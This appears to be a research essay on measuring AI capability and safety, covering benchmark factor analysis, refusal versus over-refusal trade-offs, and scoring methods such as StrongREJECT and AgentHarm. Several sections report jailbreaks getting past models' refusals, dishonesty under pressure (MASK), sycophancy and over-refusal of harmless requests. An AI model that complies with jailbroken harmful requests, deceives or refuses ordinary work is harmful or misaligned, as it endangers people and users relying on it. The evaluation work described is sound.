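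Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite it as explaining 85% of the variance, while Krakauer cites 66% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a few principal components of standard benchmark scores to predict models' performance on other tasks.

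More recent estimates of the largest factor's share also vary. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's block of 42 models and four benchmarks, it was 90%.

These shares are hard to compare because they depend on the number of benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate equally with one another at r, the first component's share is

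(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of r = 0.73, the first principal component explains 80% of the variance in standardized scores for four benchmarks and 75% for 17. If r = 0, it still explains 25% for four benchmarks, but only 6% for 17. A large share from a few benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a general ability than the same share from many.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analyzed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first principal component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even, which is consistent with a general ability. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it did well at carrying out tasks on a computer and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham couldn't interpret this pattern until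 a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

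Burnham treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests this, though training on that data might improve other skills too.

If one ability drives all the scores, a few tests will keep predicting the others. But the scores may instead rise together because developers spread their effort widely. In that case, a developer that concentrates on one field can produce a model whose scores don't fit the pattern, and a prediction method trained on earlier models will have no example of this.

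Krakauer sees signs that the correlations between scores are already weakening. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The 92% figure comes from eight models and the 64% figure from four, and Krakauer says that the later data are too few to confirm a second factor. The change in training might have loosened the correlations, but four models are also too few to establish that.

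Data on individual items show more clearly that one factor isn't enough. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They hid some answers and measured how well each structure predicted them. The chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure was 0.90 with a single general factor and 0.95 with a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark.

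Six separate factors with no general factor also reached 0.95, although this structure can't explain why the benchmarks correlate. A model's ability on the particular benchmark therefore added more to predicting its answers than its general ability did. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, since many of the 4,000 models are modified versions of the same few originals.

The number of large factors also depends on the scale of the scores. When Kearns analyzed the raw task scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns considers this factor mainly a stand-in for model size. Kearns then proposes a statistical model that first stretches the scores near the floor and ceiling and treats size as a cause of ability. This model has two large factors, which account for 41% and 36%. But a version with stretched scores and no size term had almost the same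 split, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to account for most of the difference. Including size may still be useful, since Kearns's model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit better than Ruan and colleagues' approach did.

A September 2026 Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index divides capability into four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes human test-takers, whose results make a single scale hard to defend because most people easily solve visual puzzles that many models fail, but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions.

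The four-skill version predicted left-out scores better than a one-skill version, but only 6% of the table had scores, and repeated runs arrived at different sets of skills. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. A model's score on one of these skills therefore depends on those assumptions as well as on test results.

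### When a component score is worth reporting

Even when an evaluator has measured a component directly, the total may be a better guide to the model's true ability on it. This can happen when the component has few items, so that its score is noisy, and correlates closely with the rest of the test. The statistician Shelby Haberman published a criterion for such cases in 2008, for exams taken by people. It compares two quantities:

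- for the sub-score: its reliability
- for the total: (correlation between true sub-score and true total)² × reliability of the total

A true score is the average a test-taker would get over many equivalent tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores rather than from chance. A sub-score is worth reporting separately if the observed sub-score can predict a larger share of the variation in true sub-scores than the total score can.

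Suppose 50 of an exam's 400 items are on law, and models' true pass rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, both on law and overall. With 50 items, chance adds an error of about 6.5 points, so the law score has a reliability of about 100 / (100 + 42) = 0.70. With all 400 items, the error is about 2.3 points, and the overall score has a reliability of about 0.95.

| Correlation of true scores | Predicted by the law score | Predicted by the total | Better guide to ability in law |
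|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.61 | Law score |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77 | Total |

The sub-score and the total are equally good guides at a correlation of about 0.86. Longer tests favour the sub-score. With 200 law items, its reliability would be about 0.90, and the total would be the better guide only at correlations above about 0.97. Many benchmarks have hundreds of items, so their own scores would usually be better guides than the total, but those of short benchmarks might not be. The table behind BenchPress includes some short ones, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, with 30 problems, and the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, with six.

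Published applications of Haberman's criterion to language models are hard to find, but *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) uses a related method, empirical Bayes, to estimate performance on many small groups of items. The method combines each group's own result with a prediction from the rest of the data. The more items a group has, the more its own result counts, and for large groups the estimates match the plain averages. An evaluator can report these estimates instead of choosing between a noisy sub-score and the total.

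Haberman's criterion is based on average error over all test-takers. At a correlation of 0.90, the total score predicts ability in law better on average than the 50 law items do, but the law items would be far more informative about a model that is excellent overall and very poor at law.

### Why a small typical error can hide a large one

BenchPress's median error has the same limitation. If a method misses by 4 points on each of 99 models, its median error is 4 whether it misses by 10 points or 60 on the hundredth.

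Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the typical error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times that for the easiest. They also calculated ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, which averaged about 27 points wide. At that width, a prediction of 60 would have a range of about 46 to 74. The 90% applies to all predictions together, so the scores outside their ranges could be concentrated among a few unusual models.

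The researchers can identify some of the riskier predictions in advance by estimating risk from how much different prediction methods disagree and how much related data the table contains. For the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, the median error was 1.8 points. This makes the method useful for deciding which routine tests to skip.

Risk estimates of this kind can't detect a difference between models that doesn't affect the known scores. Suppose two models have identical scores on five general tests, but one developer has also trained its model intensively to find security flaws in software. BenchPress would predict the same cybersecurity score for both, with the same estimated risk, because its inputs are the same. A better algorithm wouldn't help if it used only those five scores. To detect the difference, the evaluator would have to run the cybersecurity test, or at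 least a closely related one.

When a new model is unusual, it is often because it is stronger than all earlier ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) examines the smaller problem of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. Most of the methods it compares rely on patterns in other models' answers, and they work well when the new model resembles the old ones. But when fitted to the weaker half, or the weaker 70%, of the models and tested on the strongest 30%, all but one of the pattern-based methods did worse than averaging the model's scores on a random tenth of the questions.

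How much one large miss counts depends on the measure of accuracy. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way of filling in tables on an earlier version of the BenchPress data. Its accuracy measure squares each miss, so a miss of 60 points counts 225 times as much as a miss of 4, whereas one large miss would barely change a median.

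## Why safety components do not reduce to one number

A model's score on one capability test predicts its scores on others fairly well. Safety scores are less closely related, so an aggregate safety score cannot be relied on as even a rough guide to each of its components. Some safety scores rise and fall together, and some follow capability, but others are unrelated, and a few move in opposite directions.

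### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 capability benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. The table lists some of the results.

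| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a jailbreak | −0.31 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
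| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores on those benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Averaging can also hide changes, since the average of ETHICS and WMDP biosecurity might barely change as models became more capable, even though one score rose and the other fell.

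The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. The team measured how well models' confidence in their MMLU answers matched their accuracy. The Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers, while a metric that isolates the error in confidence had a correlation of only 0.20.

A commenter on the team's forum post about the results, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that more capable models usually come out later and have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect what developers did in the past and be weak evidence about the benchmark. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems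 will persist as models improve. In the post, the team notes that TruthfulQA scores had tracked model size less closely among weaker models.

Later results vary, as one would expect from that exchange. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their rating on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. But in *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, models that followed instructions better were generally safer.

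In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reviews records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records labelled correctly correlated with MMLU scores at 0.85. The correlation fell to 0.16 when they expanded the set to 20 models.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

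Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced shorter versions of safety tests and also examined how safety scores relate to one another. They collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. For the factor analysis, they used the 134 models with a valid grade on every item they kept.

The team first fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight ability estimates. It then looked for a small number of factors that could reproduce the correlations between those estimates.

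One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fitted badly: its RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between the correlations a factor model implies and the observed ones, was 0.32, and researchers usually want a value below 0.06. The RMSEA stayed above that threshold with every number of factors tested, which can happen when there are only a few benchmarks. Another measure of fit, the CFI, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and the usual minimum is 0.95.

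| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
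| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Judging harm in context, on health topics | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refuses barely predicts whether it repeats misconceptions. Refusal strictness and contextual harm are more strongly correlated, at 0.65.

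The factor names may not describe exactly what the factors measure. The team describes the names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, and Do-Not-Answer, which consists of harmful requests, is an odd fit under truthfulness. Some of the separation between factors may also come from differences in grading rather than in model behavior. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the strictness group, while phrase matching graded both in the contextual harm group. Regrading all eight benchmarks with the same judge model would help settle this.

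Truthfulness scores may also partly measure capability, since TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.81 with capability in the 2024 study. If so, the independence of truthfulness from strictness would mostly mean that more capable models are neither stricter nor laxer than less capable ones.

The number of factors is uncertain too. A standard test keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data. Three factors passed one version of this test, and two passed another. The team also fitted statistical models with one to four abilities to the item-level answers and measured how well they predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fit. Going from one ability to two improved the log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 14,718. A third ability added 6,794 and a fourth 2,286. The two-ability model scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

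Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two factors, but that they cannot clearly choose between two and three. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors each rest on just two benchmarks, so replacing a single benchmark could change the result. The 134 models are also less varied than one might expect from a sample of that size. Alibaba's Qwen family alone supplied 36 of the original 192, and several of those are closely related. Even with these limitations, the evidence is against a single factor, which failed every check.

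### How refusing more can raise the average

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with their ability on OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal benchmark, so models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. But correlations of this size leave roughly half of the variation unexplained, and some models do better than others on both kinds of benchmark.

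An unweighted average of the eight benchmarks can hide this trade-off. Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious. It gains 10 points on each of the five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests, loses 30 points on OR-Bench-Hard and stays the same on the other two. Its average rises by (5 × 10 − 30) / 8 = 2.5 points, although it now refuses many more harmless questions. The average would fall only if the loss on OR-Bench-Hard exceeded 50 points.

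The average also counts some behaviour twice. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which together have a quarter of the weight, correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely measure the same thing.

The correlations also show how poorly the average represents its components. If an evaluator standardises k benchmarks and averages them, the typical correlation between a benchmark and the total is

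√((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

where r is the mean correlation between pairs of benchmarks. Across the eight safety benchmarks, r is 0.10, so the typical correlation with the total is 0.46. Eight completely unrelated benchmarks would give 0.35, simply because each is part of the total. With r at 0.73, Epoch AI's median for capability benchmarks, the figure would be 0.87.

Reversing one component score can make an average more internally consistent. The mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18. If the evaluator reverses OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raises the score, the mean correlation rises to 0.78. The average then measures strictness very consistently. But it would be a strange safety score, because a model could improve it by refusing harmless requests, such as one to explain how to kill a computer process.

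The trade-off doesn't appear in every kind of safety test. Wang and colleagues compared the R-Judge score for recognising harmless records with AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a similar trade-off, but 0.02 among 18. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A trade-off seen in a handful of models may therefore be due to chance, though chance is much less likely to explain a correlation of −0.77 among 134.

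Of the same 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, at 0.89 out of 1, and the worst R-Judge score for recognising harmless records, at 0.04. A developer who used AgentHarm scores to choose a model for reviewing agents' actions would have picked one that flagged nearly all harmless records as harmful.

### Saturated tests in HELM Safety

A component can also keep its official weight in an average but contribute little to the differences between models' scores. This happens when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that nearly all models pass nearly all of its items. Stewart and colleagues examined the four sets of harmful prompts in HELM Safety that might measure a model's tendency to refuse. They counted an answer as a pass only if both judge models gave it full marks.

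Three of the four sets were saturated. Across 81 models, the average pass rates on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful half of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94. The average on HarmBench was 0.67.

Small differences on a saturated test are mostly noise. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items, so two models that each have a 93% chance of passing any item will often differ by three or four points by chance alone. HELM Safety's ranking of models on refusing harmful requests therefore depends mainly on HarmBench, which has only a fifth of the stated weight.

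Saturation depends on the models as well as the tests. Prompts that can't rank these models might still separate weaker ones, and they can still detect a sudden decline, such as a drop from 93% to 60% after a developer retrains a model.

### More than one ability within HarmBench

Since only HarmBench still separated the models, Stewart and colleagues asked whether its score reflects a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 requests set inside a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. For each of five random splits, the team fitted several item response models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the remaining 20%. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which Kaggle also used in Whitehill's contest and for which lower is better.

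| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, equal discriminations (Rasch) | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The second row shows the best one-dimensional model. The three-ability model beat it in all five splits, and Stewart and colleagues prefer three abilities to seven because the smaller model predicts almost as well with fewer parameters. Their evidence rules out a single ability for the AI models they tested but doesn't establish how many there are.

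A one-ability model that let discrimination vary, the most direct counterpart of the three-ability model, did much worse, with a log-loss of 0.470. The software probably failed to find good estimates for it, because it matched the training answers less well than the Rasch model, which is a special case of it, when it should have matched them at least as well. In a fairer comparison, with equal discrimination for all items in both models, log-loss still fell from 0.330 with one ability to 0.263 with three.

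Copyright is the clearest outlier. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised that text in training, and memorisation has little to do with the model's willingness to refuse.

To see whether copyright explained everything, the team removed those 100 items and compared a model with one ability to a model with separate abilities for direct and contextual requests. The two-ability model predicted better in every split, lowering log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, but this raised the typical probability given to the actual result only from about 75% to 76%. Even that gain may be overstated, because the one-ability model was of a kind that had done badly on the full set. I trust the separation of copyright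 much more than the separation of direct and contextual requests.

Refusal may be close to one-dimensional when all the items are harmful requests of a similar kind. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied factor analysis to MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and found one factor far stronger than the rest. It concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism.

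HarmBench partly supports that conclusion. Outside copyright, models' abilities on its subjects, such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm, often correlate at 0.65 to 0.85. Knowing a model's ability on one subject therefore helps predict its ability on another, but the typical error would still be at least half as large as from guessing the average.

### Equal totals, different answers

Stewart and colleagues also tested HarmBench with differential item functioning, a method exam boards use to look for unfair questions. If two groups of students are equally good at mathematics but one does worse on a mathematics question about cricket, the question probably also measures knowledge of cricket. The study compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic.

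The method compares only models of similar ability. The team estimated a single refusal ability for each model from all 398 items and sorted the models into three bands. Suppose one band contains eight OpenAI models and four Anthropic models, and six of the OpenAI models pass an item but only one of the Anthropic models does. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, which gives an odds ratio of 9. The method combines the evidence from all three bands into one odds ratio for each item.

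With 398 items, a few ratios will be large by chance. The team therefore simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer made no difference, and chose the cutoff so that only 5% of those sets would produce any flagged items. In the real data, 13 items exceeded the cutoff.

An average could cause this. Models A and B both average 70 but differ by 40 points on biological weapons. If one developer's models all resembled A and another's all resembled B, matching them on average scores would leave a large gap on every biological weapons item, which matching them on biological weapons scores would remove.

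The team similarly estimated a separate ability for each type of request and matched models on that. Only one item was still above the cutoff. A second method, which uses exact abilities instead of bands, flagged 17 items before the change and two after it. When the team matched by subject instead, cybercrime was the main exception, with two items flagged under the first method and four under the second.

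Stewart and colleagues warn against concluding that the developers' models are alike within each type. They estimated the ability for each type from the same items they were testing, so the estimate can hide a real difference between developers. Models from the same developer also share training methods, so the 21 models provide less information than 21 unrelated ones would.

The team also reported results under a less strict cutoff, a separate 5% limit for each item, and these support the warning. About 20 of the 398 items would exceed this limit by chance alone, but 94 did with a single ability, and 50 still did with an ability for each type. Matching by type seems to have removed the largest differences between the developers and left many smaller ones.

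The method tests individual items, so it can flag none even when two groups differ greatly overall. Closed models passed 78% of HarmBench items and open-weight models passed 51%, but the method flagged no items when the team compared models of equal ability from the two groups. In that case, the total score does describe the gap reasonably well.

### Whether safety really differs from capability

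Capability scores fit a single factor much better than safety scores do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied factor analysis to ten capability benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a similar analysis on eight safety benchmarks, where one factor explained 47%. Even that figure overstates how well a single score summarizes safety, because the calculation counts strong negative correlations as shared variance, just like positive ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found few factors behind capability scores.

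Several differences between the studies could account for part of this gap:

- Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose benchmarks for contrasting behaviours and included one for over-refusal. The capability study used ten popular benchmarks that developers all try to do well on.
- The safety benchmarks had several kinds of graders, whose errors could weaken the correlations or create separate factors.
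- Saturated tests correlate weakly with everything, because the models' scores hardly differ.
- The two studies tested different models, and a wider range of model sizes would strengthen the correlations between capability scores.

A better comparison uses the same models for capability and safety benchmarks, as the 2024 safetywashing study did. Among its chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, while the safety benchmarks' correlations with the general capability score ranged from −0.88 to 0.89. The choice of models can't explain that contrast, although the models were older and mostly small.

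*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the same data to compare nine of the safety benchmarks with each other. Most correlations were very low, except among three jailbreak tests. However, these nine had been chosen because they were only weakly related to capability, which removes one of the main reasons their scores might have been correlated.

Tests of the same behaviour can correlate strongly. AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between them after controlling for differences in general knowledge. Noisy measurement therefore can't explain all the weak correlations elsewhere.

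Hardy and colleagues found that capability scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard also need more than one factor when analyzed item by item. The HarmBench result comes from single items, so it is less unusual than it may seem beside the 75% for whole capability benchmarks. A fair comparison sets that 75% against the 47%.

I think most of the remaining gap comes from what earns points on the tests. A model can get better at mathematics without losing points on a coding test, and developers want high scores on both. But a model that becomes stricter loses points on over-refusal, so each developer has to decide how cautious its models should be, and developers decide differently.

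The negative correlation between the two scores could shrink or turn positive if most developers taught their models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, because this would raise both scores. In today's models, refusing more harmful requests goes with more over-refusal, and predictions based on that pattern would then be wrong for the new models.

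## Harm scores that mix what a model can do with what it will do

In the example of models A and B, a hazard score was the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Many tests instead grade how much harm the model's response would do. To do harm, a model has to comply with the request and be good enough at the task. It can therefore get a low harm score by refusing or by being incompetent, and the score doesn't show which.

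### Two ways to score 0.18

In the simplest case,

harm = ability × compliance

Compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model tries to carry out. Ability is the share of those attempts that succeed. In item response theory, by contrast, "ability" on a safety benchmark usually means refusing. Suppose model C has high ability and low compliance, while model D has low ability and high compliance.

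| | Ability | Compliance | Harm now | Harm if ability rises to 1 | Harm if compliance rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Model D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Model C's low score depends on its safeguards, such as refusal training and output filters. If an attacker gets past them, or steals the model and removes them, harm rises fivefold. Its developer should put money into security and into testing the safeguards.

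Model D scores low because it is not very capable, and its developer will probably train a stronger successor. If the successor complies with harmful requests as readily as D does, harm could also rise fivefold without anyone attacking the model. D needs refusal training before the upgrade, and better security would help little.

Ability can change quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by 2025. If ability at a harmful task rose eightfold and compliance stayed the same, harm would also rise eightfold.

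Since neither factor can be above 1, each must be at least as large as their product. A harm score of 0.82 means that ability and compliance are both between 0.82 and 1, while a score of 0.18 means only that both are between 0.18 and 1. We can therefore infer much less about either factor from a low score than from a high one, even though the low score looks more reassuring.

Multiplying a model's average capability by its average willingness gives the right harm score only if the model is equally willing to do the tasks it is good at and the tasks it is bad at. Suppose a model is capable of five out of ten harmful tasks and agrees to five. Harm is 0.5 if they are the same five and zero if it agrees only to the five it can't do, but the product of the averages is 0.25 in both cases.

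### StrongREJECT grades the answer as well as the refusal

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built both factors into the score for each answer. Their benchmark has 313 harmful requests. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

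where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 4 for specific and a 3 for convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, so it scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that cheerfully agrees to help and then contains nothing specific or convincing.

The team designed the formula because many jailbreak papers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. When the team tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

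"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared automatic graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that only searched for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase-matching grader's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks correlated with the human ranking at −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

Two further experiments suggested a reason. Jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals tend to make the model less capable, and a grader that checks only for refusals misses this loss of capability.

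A model's average StrongREJECT score equals the share of requests it answered multiplied by the average quality of those answers. An average of 0.18 could mean it answered 20% of requests with an average quality of 0.9, or 90% with an average quality of 0.2. The judge model already records refusals and ratings separately, so an evaluator could publish both factors without running another test.

The quality factor measures how convincing an answer is, which may not match how well it would work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaced "convincing" with "correct". Under its rubric, a 1 means that someone following the answer would almost certainly fail, and a 5 means that they would almost certainly succeed. Fluent but wrong instructions could get a high rating under the original rubric and a low one under this version. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) still used the original wording.

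### AgentHarm reports the two parts

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as search and email. The benchmark has 110 basic harmful tasks in 11 categories, and variants bring the total to 440. The tools are simulated, so the agents' actions have no real-world effects.

Most of the grading consists of fixed checks, and an agent can get partial credit. In a task about ordering a fake passport, for example, the checks cover whether the agent used all the necessary tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address and wrote a relevant email.

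The harm score is the average grade over all tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report how often the model refused and how well it did on the tasks it didn't refuse. The table shows results for four models of the time, first with plain requests and then with a jailbreak.

| Model | Harm score | Refused | Harm score with jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
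| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

With plain requests, Gemini and Claude look about equally safe. With the jailbreak, Gemini refused less often than Claude but still did less harm, so Claude was probably more capable at these tasks. The comparison is rough because a technical error forced the team to leave out about 16% of the tasks for Gemini. The jailbreak hardly changed Mistral's score, since Mistral almost never refused plain requests.

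Multiplying the share of tasks a model doesn't refuse by its score on those tasks usually gives something close to its overall harm score. With the jailbreak, GPT-4o didn't refuse 86.4% of tasks and scored 84.2% on them, and 0.864 × 0.842 gives 72.7%. But when the researchers told Mistral to refuse harmful requests, it refused 32.7% of tasks and still had a harm score of 69.1%. The tasks it didn't refuse could have contributed at most 67.3 points, so at least 1.8 points must have come from tasks it refused. This can happen because AgentHarm counts a task as refused if the agent refuses at any point, even after it has completed several steps.

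The score on non-refused tasks is an imperfect measure of ability because each model is graded on a different set of tasks, and the set may be small. With a refusal rate of 85.2%, Claude is graded on 39 of the 264 tasks in the public test set. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) has a similar problem with its figures for how often harm follows an agent's tool call. Mistral-7B's rate is 100%, but this is based on 23 cases, and the 95% confidence interval goes down to about 86%.

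AgentHarm includes a harmless version of each task, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Models almost never refuse these, so the scores measure ability on nearly the same set of tasks for every model. Claude scored 82% on the harmless tasks and 81.9% on the harmful ones it attempted under a jailbreak. This jailbreak seems to have left Claude's ability intact, unlike many that Souly and colleagues tested.

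Some refusals can be scored as inability. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes wrote a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. If the judge model doesn't classify such a post as a refusal, the lost points make GPT-4o appear less capable.

A model can also get a good harm score by failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score in Wang and colleagues' comparison. But Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 models often failed to write tool calls in a valid format, so part of its good score may reflect tasks it couldn't do.

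*SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, measures refusals separately to help show whether a low harm score comes from refusal or inability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half of the harmful tasks and completed fewer of them than other models did, so its low harm score came at least partly from refusals.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI monitors the risks of leading models. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Both findings can be true, because the index combines a model's capability with its safety, and capability can rise faster than safeguards improve. Concordia AI also launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change of method could account for some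 of the rise.

Concordia AI's first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model to date had risen by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These rises don't show how much was due to greater capability and how much to weaker safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the index is capability × (1 − safety / 100), and that the riskiest model has a capability of 55 and a safety score of 80. A new model could raise the highest index by 31% with about 17 more points of capability or about 6 fewer points of safety.

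Concordia AI also publishes separate capability and safety scores, which suggest that capability was the main cause of the rise in its indices. Models that reason step by step scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. For cyber offence, the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55 to 92 in a year, and the best score on hacking challenges rose from 25 to 40. Chemical knowledge improved only slightly, and the chemical index rose least.

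The cause is less clear for loss of control, where the index rose most. Concordia AI reported a sharp increase for xAI's Grok models and low scores on the MASK honesty test, on which 30% of models scored below 50. Low scores in one quarter don't show that honesty declined.

An index can also stay level while both of its parts change. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout the year. If their capabilities rose as other developers' did, their safety scores must have risen enough to offset the increase. The industry maximum can't show improvements like these because it is the highest index so far, which never falls even when later models are safer.

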